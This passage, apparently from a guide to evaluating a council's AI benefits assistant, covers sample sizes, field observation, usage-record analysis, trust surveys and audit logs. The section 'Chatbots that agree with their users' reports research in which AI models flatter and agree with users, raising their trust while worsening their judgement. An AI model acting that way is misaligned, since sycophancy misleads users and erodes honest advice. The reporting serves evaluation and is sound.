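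Repeats are less useful for estimating overall accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running every question a second time reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions. Miller also advises against making the model's output less random just to steady the results, because the test would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

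### Several answers from the same person

Answers from the same person tend to be similar, because a careful caseworker catches much more of the wrong advice she sees than a hurried one does. A standard formula corrects for this similarity.

If N is the total number of answers, m the number from each person and r the correlation between answers from the same person, then

equivalent number of independent answers = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

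Suppose 20 people do 10 tasks each and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2. The 200 answers carry as much information as 200 ÷ 2.8, or about 71, independent ones. For a success rate of 85%, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 8. Adding tasks can't make up for having too few people, because with this correlation 20 people can never provide more information than 100 independent answers would.

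This affects the earlier example, in which 20 caseworkers rejected 22 of 60 pieces of wrong advice. If each caseworker saw three pieces and the correlation between decisions by the same person was 0.2, the 60 decisions carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. The true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 51%, which is still far below the 90% threshold. The result for right advice is less clear. Caseworkers followed 93% of it, and after this correction the shortfall from the 95% threshold could easily be due to chance.

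Test questions can be related in the same way. Miller measured the uncertainty of a model's score on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found it was about three times as large as when calculated without accounting for the grouping. The score was therefore only about as precise as one from a test with a ninth as many questions, all unrelated.

### Sample sizes for each purpose

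When the council compares two versions of the assistant, the sample size it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. Halving that difference requires about four times as many people or questions. If both versions answer the same questions, the assessor should compare them question by question, which removes some of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points this way takes 969 questions, even without variation between runs.

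The figures for comparisons in the table give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. All rows assume independent answers, so the council needs more answers if each person does several tasks.

| Purpose | Target | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding common faults | 84% chance of seeing a fault that affects 31% of users | 5 people in each round |
| Finding rarer faults | 85% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of users | 37 people |
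| Estimating a success rate | Within 5 percentage points, for a rate near 85% | About 200 people, and another 200 who write in a second language |
| Comparing two versions with users | A rise in success from 70% to 80% | About 290 people for each version |
| Comparing two versions without users | A 3-point difference in accuracy | About 970 questions, or more if answers vary between runs |
| Bounding a rare harm | No more than 1 in 100 conversations | 300 conversations with no harm |
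| Bounding a very rare harm | No more than 1 in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 conversations with no harm |

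## Observing people who use the product in their own setting

Field observation can show how a caseworker's use of the benefits assistant changes in the office when the phone rings halfway through a claim or the network slows down. It can also show what she does with the assistant's answers. In a test, by contrast, the assessor chooses the task, the room and the time.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of specialist emergency dispatchers, notes that observing people in their own setting is fundamental to interface research but less prominent in research on people working with AI, especially in medicine. It recommends observing early, because the findings can determine where an AI tool belongs in the work, or whether it should be built at all.

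### The procedure

Three methods of observation are common. In contextual inquiry, the observer watches someone work and discusses the work with them as it happens. In shadowing, the observer follows one person through a shift and interrupts as little as possible. In a diary study, people record their own use over days or weeks. This covers moments when no observer could be present, but it depends on what people remember to write down.

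1. Choose sites that differ. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, picked 8 of 16 clinics so that the sample included busy and quiet ones, and ones where staff used the tool a lot or a little. The council could choose a busy office, a quiet one and some caseworkers who work from home.
2. Agree access and consent. Managers can let an observer into the building, but each caseworker should decide for herself whether to take part. She needs to know what the observer will write down and that her manager won't see it.
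3. Watch the work before the product arrives, if there is time. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), researchers followed intensive care teams on their morning rounds before showing them any AI-based information. Without such a baseline, the council might blame the assistant for a shortcut that caseworkers have taken for years.
4. Watch whole tasks. For a caseworker, that means from opening the claim to sending the decision letter. An observer who stops when she clicks "Accept" will miss what happens to the letter.
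5. Note workarounds and unused features. A workaround is a way of getting the job done that the designers didn't plan, such as a handwritten list of questions the assistant gets wrong. A checklist helps observers look for the same things. The one in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of software developers, covers planning, prompting, use of the AI's output, response to failures, checking, design decisions and switching between tools. Those developers worked on an application that the researchers had specified, so the study was closer to a usability test, but the checklist would also suit an office.
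6. Interview on the spot. The intensive care researchers usually talked to clinicians for 10 to 20 minutes after the rounds, about the hardest cases of the day. "You closed that window quickly. What were you looking for?" will get a more useful answer than "Do you usually read the explanation?"
7. Code the notes. The observer gives each event a short label, such as "copied unread", and counts the labels. A second person should label some of the notes separately to see whether the two agree.
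8. Check the findings with the people observed. A caseworker who seemed to ignore an answer may have read it on her other screen. If she disputes a finding and the observer still believes it, the assessor should report both accounts.

### The eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of its about 4.5 million people with diabetes each year, but it had only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google Health had built a system that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

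*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first published studies of how people use a deep learning system in patient care. To study what happened when nurses used the system, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients.

The researchers first studied how the clinics worked without AI. Most nurses felt able to recognise a diseased eye but couldn't judge how severe the disease was. Beede and colleagues report that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and that some sent suspicious ones by instant message to get a quicker reply. Nurses hoped the AI system would help them learn and would prove their readings to doctors who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

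Once the system was in use, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain standard, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the system rejected an image, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

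The system also needed an internet connection, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

Observers also saw that faster referrals affected patients' choices. Patients used to get a referral days or weeks later, but now they could get one on the spot, with the cost and travel it involved. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study for this reason. An accuracy test can't detect this effect, because it has no images from patients who stayed away. If those patients were mainly poorer or lived further from a hospital, the test sample would also be unrepresentative.

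In response to the team's observations, eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so a blurred photograph no longer led to an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The researchers later held design workshops with nurses at the next sites.

The system could be accurate and still leave a clinic with a queue. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which followed 7,651 Thai patients from 2018 to 2020, found that it was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. A more capable model might have coped with darker images, but it wouldn't have sped up the internet or shortened the trip to the specialist's clinic. The problems did have remedies, though, and Google Research reports that its screening model has since provided over a million screenings with partners in India,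 Thailand and Australia.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, combined observation with measured outcomes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officers' notes.

In the 2024 version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months, and that by the last month the share was 80.6% at one clinic and 40.7% at another. These records don't show why the clinics differed. Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for problems the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

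*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda then tested the new version extensively, gave it to half the clinicians, and shadowed some at every clinic during the first month. Observers found that responses arrived too late to be useful. Testing had missed this because the delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, so even fast advice came after the decision.

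To measure whether clinicians acted on the advice, Penda calculated the share of visits in which the final check was still red. At first, this share was 35% to 40% for clinicians with the tool and about the same for those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but hid. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

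Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, after repairs and with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
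| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. The later figures are clearer, but the repairs and the coaching overlapped, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The doctors saw only the notes. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

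Patients' own reports were less encouraging. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. But every clinician who had the tool and answered Penda's survey said it improved care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would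 need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

The trial also showed how often clinicians passed over good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. These counts suggest under-reliance but don't explain it. Finding the reasons requires going to the clinics. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* observed and interviewed staff there, and in some sessions traced a consultation with them from login to follow-up.

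The council should copy this timing by putting observers in its offices in the first weeks of a pilot, on a busy day when all the pilot's caseworkers are logged in.

### Observation through usage records

An observer can watch a few dozen people, while the provider may hold a record of every conversation. Nobody can read 40,000 conversations a month, and tenants wouldn't want anyone to. Some AI companies therefore use software that groups conversations and shows analysts only the groups.

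Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own tool in *Clio* (2024). According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the tool works roughly as follows. A language model writes a short description of one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. The software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The software drops groups with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then rates each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. In the full version, the software also arranges the groups under broader headings.

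For the benefits assistant, an analyst might see a group of 900 conversations (an invented figure) in which tenants ask whether a new flatmate affects their benefit. If no test task covers flatmates, the assessor should write one. The software could also group conversations by behaviour, such as tenants repeating a question or asking for a human, and compare the months before and after the council loads new rates.

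The minimum group size of 50 makes the method unsuitable for the council's claim about harm, because the threshold of 1 in 10,000 allows four harmful conversations a month, too few to form a group. Smaller groups would reveal more but could expose individuals. *Clio* warns that, even with the minimum, personal details could get through if several safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries.

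Usage records also end when the conversation does. A tenant may thank the assistant and then miss her deadline. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), which used search logs to study a company's staff, cautions that the logs reflect searches and clicks, but not trust or satisfaction. Linking the records to later events helps show what happened after the conversation. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, an AI assistant made staff faster and raised customers' ratings but didn't improve the study's objective measure of quality, based on customers trying again. The council could similarly count how many tenants phone within a week of a conversation, but it would have to identify them.

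Interviews can cover some of what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic has released transcripts of interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 people about AI in their work. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used them in *The Fabricated Front* to study what AI use hides from colleagues and clients, including how much attention a worker paid and whether she was unsure. For example, a well-written letter used to be some evidence that its sender had thought about it, but a manager who reads one now may have no idea whether the sender did.

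### One claim, from advice to letter

In this invented example, an observer spends a day with each of six caseworkers. The assistant now shows the rule and figures behind each result, as the expert reviewers recommended. These are the notes on one claim.

| Time | What the observer saw | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | The caseworker opens a claim. The panel already shows "Not eligible" and a paragraph of reasons. | Advice seen first |
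| 10:43 | The phone rings. She spends four minutes on another claim. | Interruption |
| 10:47 | She clicks "Accept" and pastes the paragraph into the decision letter. She hasn't opened the claimant's documents or scrolled past the first line. | Copied unread |
| 10:48 | She sends the letter to her team leader for approval. | Handover |

When the observer asks about the paragraph, the caseworker says that the letter needs reasons and that her team leader checks every letter. The team leader says he checks the address and the amount, since the caseworker has already checked the rest. Neither of them checks the paragraph, because each assumes the other does.

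The six caseworkers received 120 pieces of advice and copied 30 of them without reading them or opening the claimant's documents. This undermines the claim that caseworkers reject at least 90% of wrong eligibility advice. If wrong advice is as common among the 30 as among the rest, caseworkers can reject at most 75% of it, even if they catch every error in the advice they do read. The claim could still be true if caseworkers copy advice unread only for ordinary tenancies, where the assistant is usually right. A benefits officer should therefore check all 30 decisions.

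The observation also supports the earlier concern that the test with seeded errors, in which caseworkers decide before they see the advice, understates over-reliance.

### Where observation misleads

Six people are a small sample. If the correlation between decisions by the same caseworker is 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, the 120 decisions carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The true share copied unread could then be from about 12% to 44%. If errors are evenly spread, even 12% would leave the claim just short of its threshold. Sites also differ. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%, so a team that visited a single clinic might have found either a minor problem or a severe one.

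People also behave differently when someone is watching. A caseworker with an observer beside her will probably read more than usual, which would make 25% an underestimate. Staying for several days helps, because people get used to the observer. The council can also check whether caseworkers take longer to click "Accept" after receiving the advice on observed days than on other days.

Observers tend to see what they expect. One who thinks caseworkers are careless may record "copied unread" when a caseworker has read the whole paragraph quickly. Notes should separate what happened from the observer's interpretation. The observer's employer also matters. Google's researchers and Penda's staff each studied their own organisation's system, which gave them access and the power to fix things, but an outsider might have asked harder questions. The provider of the benefits assistant shouldn't choose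 which caseworkers the council watches.

Observation is slow. If each day of watching takes another two days to write up and code, six days of watching take 18 working days in total (an invented estimate), and the council may need to repeat part of the work after a major update.

The observer's notes also cover claimants, although nobody has asked for their consent. The observer can see their names, incomes and illnesses on the caseworker's screen and hear them on the phone. Observers should not write down names or record the screen, and caseworkers should ask callers whether someone else may listen. Usage records need the same care. Penda trained its clinicians to leave identifying details out of their notes, but its staff still found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Tenants have had no such training, and a tenant who asks about her sister may well type her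 sister's name.

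## Asking users and the public whether they trust the product

Assessors can use a survey to learn whether people trust a product, including people who avoid it. An observer can see a caseworker click "Accept" but can't see whether she believes the benefits assistant's advice, and won't meet the tenant who avoids the assistant because she fears it will report her to fraud investigators. Survey answers are evidence only about trust, so the assessor still needs other evidence to judge whether the assistant deserves it.

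### The procedure

1. Decide what the survey should measure. "I can trust the AI" is about trust. "How satisfied were you with this chat?" is about satisfaction, and a tenant may answer it with the size of her benefit in mind. "Did you have to contact the council again about the same question?" is about experience, and the council can check some of the answers against its phone records.
2. Pick a validated scale. A scale is a set of statements that people rate. Researchers validate it by testing whether the statements belong together and whether the scores differ when they should. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, advise against single questions and home-made questionnaires, which usually lack such tests and make it hard to compare results. Changing the wording can also change what a scale measures, so a translation for tenants needs its own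 trial.
3. Choose when to ask. Straight after a conversation, a tenant remembers the chat but doesn't yet know whether the advice was right. The council should ask some tenants again a few weeks later, when they have had a decision letter. To judge the effect of an update, it also needs answers to the same questions from before the update.
4. Sample beyond volunteers. A pop-up at the end of a chat misses everyone who gave up halfway or never opened the assistant. The council should draw names at random from its list of claimants, contact them by letter and phone in languages they read and speak, and remind those who don't answer. Few people may reply even then. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers about their AI tools, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The council should publish its response rate and compare the people who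 replied with all claimants by age, language and type of claim. It can ask all 60 caseworkers, but someone outside their management should collect the answers.
5. Compare the answers with performance. The assessor sets trust scores beside the assistant's accuracy on the same kinds of question in the same weeks. High trust in answers that are often wrong is a warning sign.

### Trust scales and the System Usability Scale

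In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. They designed it for automated systems, and researchers now often replace "the system" with "the AI". Five of its 12 items express distrust and seven express trust. In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues proposed a shorter scale for AI, partly based on the older one.

Some newer scales divide trust by its source. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents 27 items that form two groups, one for cognitive trust, based on a judgement of competence, and one for affective trust, based on feeling.

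The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in 1986, measures how easy people find a product to use. Assessors sometimes include it in trust surveys, but none of its items are about trust.

| Scale | Sample items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 12 items | "I can trust the AI"; "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner" | Ratings from 1 to 7. The original method reverses the distrust items and combines all 12 into one score |
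| Hoffman and colleagues, 8 items | "The outputs of the AI are very predictable"; "I am wary of the AI" | Ratings from 1 to 5. Reverse the "wary" item, then average all eight |
| System Usability Scale, 10 items | "I thought the system was easy to use"; "I found the system unnecessarily complex" | Ratings from 1 to 5. Subtract 1 from each positive item's rating and subtract each negative item's rating from 5. Add the results and multiply by 2.5 |

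On the System Usability Scale, someone who gives every positive item a 4 and every negative item a 2 gets 3 points on each of the ten items. Her total is 30 of a possible 40 points, which is reported as 75 out of 100. This score reflects how usable she found the product, not the percentage of tasks she completed, so a tenant can find the assistant very easy to use and still leave with the wrong deadline.

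### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Scharowski and colleagues tested both trust scales on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly, and filled in both scales after each video. The chatbot either gave correct answers, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, or made mistakes, such as that the sky is brown. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

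Scores on both scales differed clearly between good and bad systems. On Jian and colleagues' scale, mean trust was 4.53 for the good chatbot and 1.78 for the bad one, and mean distrust was 2.13 and 4.60. But any adult would notice that the bad chatbot was wrong, so the experiment shows that the scales respond to failures people can see. A tenant who reads a fluent but wrong answer about her sister's arrival probably won't notice the error, so she has no reason to lower her rating.

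The researchers also used factor analysis, which identifies items that people answer in similar ways. Answers to Hoffman and colleagues' eight items fitted a single factor, trust. Answers to the older scale didn't fit one factor and fitted better with two, trust and distrust, although even then the fit was poor in three of the four video conditions. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.67, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, but not always.

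The second factor could come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread, and this alone can make them look like a separate factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the question unsettled, but they favour two factors because research on trust between people also suggests that someone can trust and distrust at the same time.

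They recommend Hoffman and colleagues' scale for measuring trust alone. For the older scale, they recommend averaging the trust and distrust items separately and never combining the two scores. They would also drop "I am wary of the AI", which was about equally related to trust and distrust, and "I am familiar with the AI", which was only weakly related to trust. That leaves six trust items and four distrust items. Because the fit was poor, they want users of the scale to check it on their own data first, or to share the data if the sample is too small for that.

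A combined score can hide a difference that matters to the council. Suppose an experienced caseworker averages 6 on trust and 4 on distrust because she relies on the assistant for ordinary tenancies but double-checks its advice on self-employed claims. A new colleague averages 4 on trust and 1 on distrust because he hasn't seen enough of it to form an opinion. If the assessor reverses the distrust ratings and averages all ten items, both score 5.2, even though her trust is close to calibrated and he has little to base his on.

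### Chatbots that agree with their users

People may also trust a chatbot because it tells them what they want to hear. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested its effects in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in the journal Science (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The researchers also found that 11 AI models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice.

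In the experiment closest to everyday use, 800 people told a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and they assigned participants to the two conditions at random. Participants then rated the chatbot on a scale that separates performance trust, with items such as "is dependable" and "is meticulous", from moral trust, with items such as "is truthful" and "has integrity".

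People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated it 8% higher for performance trust and 9% higher for both moral trust and the quality of its answers. They were also more inclined to use it again. But they believed 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

The other two experiments used written scenarios in which online commenters had judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply from an adviser. Those who read an agreeing reply felt more in the right than those who read a critical one, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the second of these, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the adviser less when told it was an AI, but its reply influenced them just as much. So a low trust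 score doesn't show that people will resist bad advice.

None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from people liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. The conflicts in the live chats were also deliberately ambiguous, so the agreeing chatbot may sometimes have been right. The written scenarios are better evidence that flattery made people's judgement worse, though only by the standards of the online commenters.

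Questions about housing benefit usually have a right answer, but tenants still hope for a particular one. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them. A tenant who hopes her sister's arrival won't affect her benefit may trust an assistant more for telling her so, even if the answer is wrong and she later has to repay £540. The assessor should report trust separately for tenants who got welcome and unwelcome answers, and check the accuracy of both kinds.

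### Developers who felt faster than they were

Skilled users can misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task.

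| When | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

In a survey, these developers would have said they worked faster, although the measurements showed they worked slower. The true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from what they believed.

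The first trial found a slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

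METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

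The first trial is therefore poor evidence about how fast developers work with AI now, but it is still useful evidence about surveys. As far as METR knows, it is the only study of AI and productivity that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Because it had only 16 participants, it can show that a large gap between the two is possible but not how common such gaps are.

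The wording of a question matters too. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast. Three questions about the value of the work, rather than its speed, gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey team could see the public work of two of the seven respondents who reported the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

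The council will probably want to know how much time the assistant saves. It can ask caseworkers, but it shouldn't base staffing decisions on their answers. It should time a random sample of claims handled with the assistant and another handled without it.

### What surveys reveal that logs don't

The usage log has no record of people who never open the assistant, whether because they can't use it, don't know about it or are afraid of it. A survey can reach some of them. Suppose the council writes to 1,000 claimants chosen at random and 400 reply, of whom 120 have never used the assistant. Thirty of these say they were afraid that the council would use their questions against them, and 20 say that it doesn't work with their screen reader. (All figures are invented.)

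These answers are more dependable than ratings of accuracy because they are about the tenants' own experience. A tenant knows she was afraid to ask something, even if she may not know whether the assistant applied the right rule. Open questions such as "Was there anything you wanted to ask but didn't?" work well, and they also bring in complaints from people who would never fill in a complaints form. Despite its doubts about self-reported gains, METR recommends surveys because they are cheap, reach many people and can cover matters that are very hard to study in other ways.

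Trust also affects whether tenants use the assistant, and those who avoid it gain nothing from its correct answers. When trust is low, the council should look for the cause. If the assistant often makes mistakes, the provider needs to fix it. If it is accurate but tenants fear how the council will use their questions, a clear privacy promise could help, provided the council keeps it.

### Surveys of the public

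National and international polls ask about AI in general. The largest recent study of trust, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), used representative online panels in each country. The team surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 66% used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). At least 20% therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, which is another reason not to treat use as a sign of trust.

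Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that 83% of respondents expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, and that people in emerging economies were more willing to trust it than people in advanced ones. It also reports that more people considered AI untrustworthy than in the same team's previous study, done before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that this comparison covers 17 countries and uses a different sample each time, so it can show a general trend but not how individuals changed their minds.

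Two newer surveys, each covering 37 countries, were published in September 2026. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern, though trust varies widely and worry is high in Western countries. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. These findings can both be right, since someone can be hopeful about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs.

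Pew also asked more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026 whom they trust to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In a surprising number of countries, respondents trusted China more than the United States or the European Union.

These polls can't measure whether tenants trust the council's assistant, because someone answering a question about "AI" may be thinking of self-driving cars or her son's homework. They are useful as background, since people who are wary of all AI may give a new assistant low ratings. The council can check for this by adding one question about AI in general to its own survey and comparing the answers.

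### An update that lowers accuracy but not trust

In this invented example, the provider updates the benefits assistant at the start of March. Benefits officers check 400 random public conversations from February and another 400 from March. The share with correct answers falls from 90% to 80%. At the end of each conversation, the assistant invites the tenant to rate the six trust items from Jian and colleagues' scale. Each month, 8% reply, and their mean trust rating rises from 5.6 in February to 5.7 in March, out of 7.

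The council can conclude that the assistant has become less accurate. With samples of this size, the true fall is probably between 5 and 15 percentage points. At 40,000 conversations a month, a fall of 10 points means about 8,000 wrong answers instead of 4,000. The claim that at least 85% of conversations leave people with the correct next step is now in serious doubt, because it would be true only if many tenants worked out the right step despite a wrong answer.

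The trust score doesn't offset any of this, even though it is statistically quite precise. If each conversation is with a different person, an 8% response rate gives 3,200 replies a month. With a typical spread in the ratings (a standard deviation of 1.3), trust among people who reply probably rose by 0.04 to 0.16 points, so the provider could truthfully announce a statistically significant increase.

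But that calculation treats respondents as a random sample, when they chose whether to reply. Tenants who got a useless answer may have closed the chat before the invitation appeared. A fall of just 0.01 in mean trust among the 92% who didn't reply would cancel out the rise. If their mean fell from 5.6 to 5.4, the mean for all users would also be about 5.4. The council therefore can't say whether trust among its tenants rose or fell.

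It also can't show why the score rose among those who replied. The update may have made the assistant friendlier or more inclined to agree. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeing chatbot scored over 0.4 points higher on trust than the critical one on a scale from 0 to 7, so a much smaller change in manner could account for the 0.1-point rise.

Breaking the results down by subject is more informative.

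| Subject of the conversation | Share of conversations | Accuracy, February | Accuracy, March | Mean trust, February | Mean trust, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tenancies | 80% | 92% | 88% | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Self-employed tenants | 20% | 82% | 48% | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Most of the damage is to self-employed tenants, who now get a wrong answer about half the time. Those who replied to the survey trust the assistant as much as everyone else does, so their trust is badly calibrated. The survey doesn't show how many of them acted on a wrong answer. Finding that out would require a test that records what people do, like the one with seeded errors.

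The council should ask the provider to restore the February version, or at least to send self-employed tenants to a benefits officer until the fault is fixed. It should also contact the self-employed tenants who used the assistant in March, starting with those who may have a deadline coming up. Their trust will probably fall when they hear about the mistakes, and lower trust is justified until the provider has repaired the assistant.

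## Keeping an audit trail that can explain a failure

Tests and surveys give the council averages. When one claimant loses money, the council has to find out what happened in her case, often months later, so it needs a record the system made at the time. Shneiderman's model for such a record is the "flight data recorder for every robot". In a talk, Shneiderman (2021) said it could be used to analyse failures, understand near misses and plan preventive maintenance.

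### What made flight recorders work

The RTInsights trade article *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* attributes much of the success of US crash investigators to sealed recorders that capture what both the pilots and the aircraft did. With both kinds of data, investigators can tell a mechanical fault from a pilot's mistake. The recorders run on every flight, so nobody has to predict which flight will go wrong. An independent agency examines the recordings and publishes its findings.

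Gregory Falco, Shneiderman and others have proposed similar recorders for AI products. Falco wants them even in cheap products such as robot lawnmowers. He and his co-authors would make companies publish the data so that outside analysts can study it, according to Stanford HAI. They also propose annual audits modelled on financial ones, according to *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, an article from UMIACS at the University of Maryland. The council couldn't publish the benefits assistant's records in full, because they contain claimants' incomes and illnesses, but it could let an independent auditor read them.

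The council's situation differs from aviation in two ways. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a wrong deadline may go unnoticed until a claimant complains, so the council has to keep the records of ordinary days for a long time. A flight recorder is also sealed, while the assistant's log is a file on the provider's computers, where the provider could change it.

### What to record

| Field | What the log should hold | What an investigator can learn from it |
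|---|---|---|
| Time | When each step began and ended | Which rules were in force |
| User role | Tenant, caseworker or team leader, with a code instead of a name | Who could have acted |
| Input | The question or claim details exactly as the system received them | Whether the user left out a fact |
| Model and prompt version | The model, its standing instructions and its settings | Whether an update changed the answer |
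| Documents retrieved | Title, version and passage | Whether the source was current |
| Tool actions | Each calculation or look-up, with its result | Whether a figure or date was wrong |
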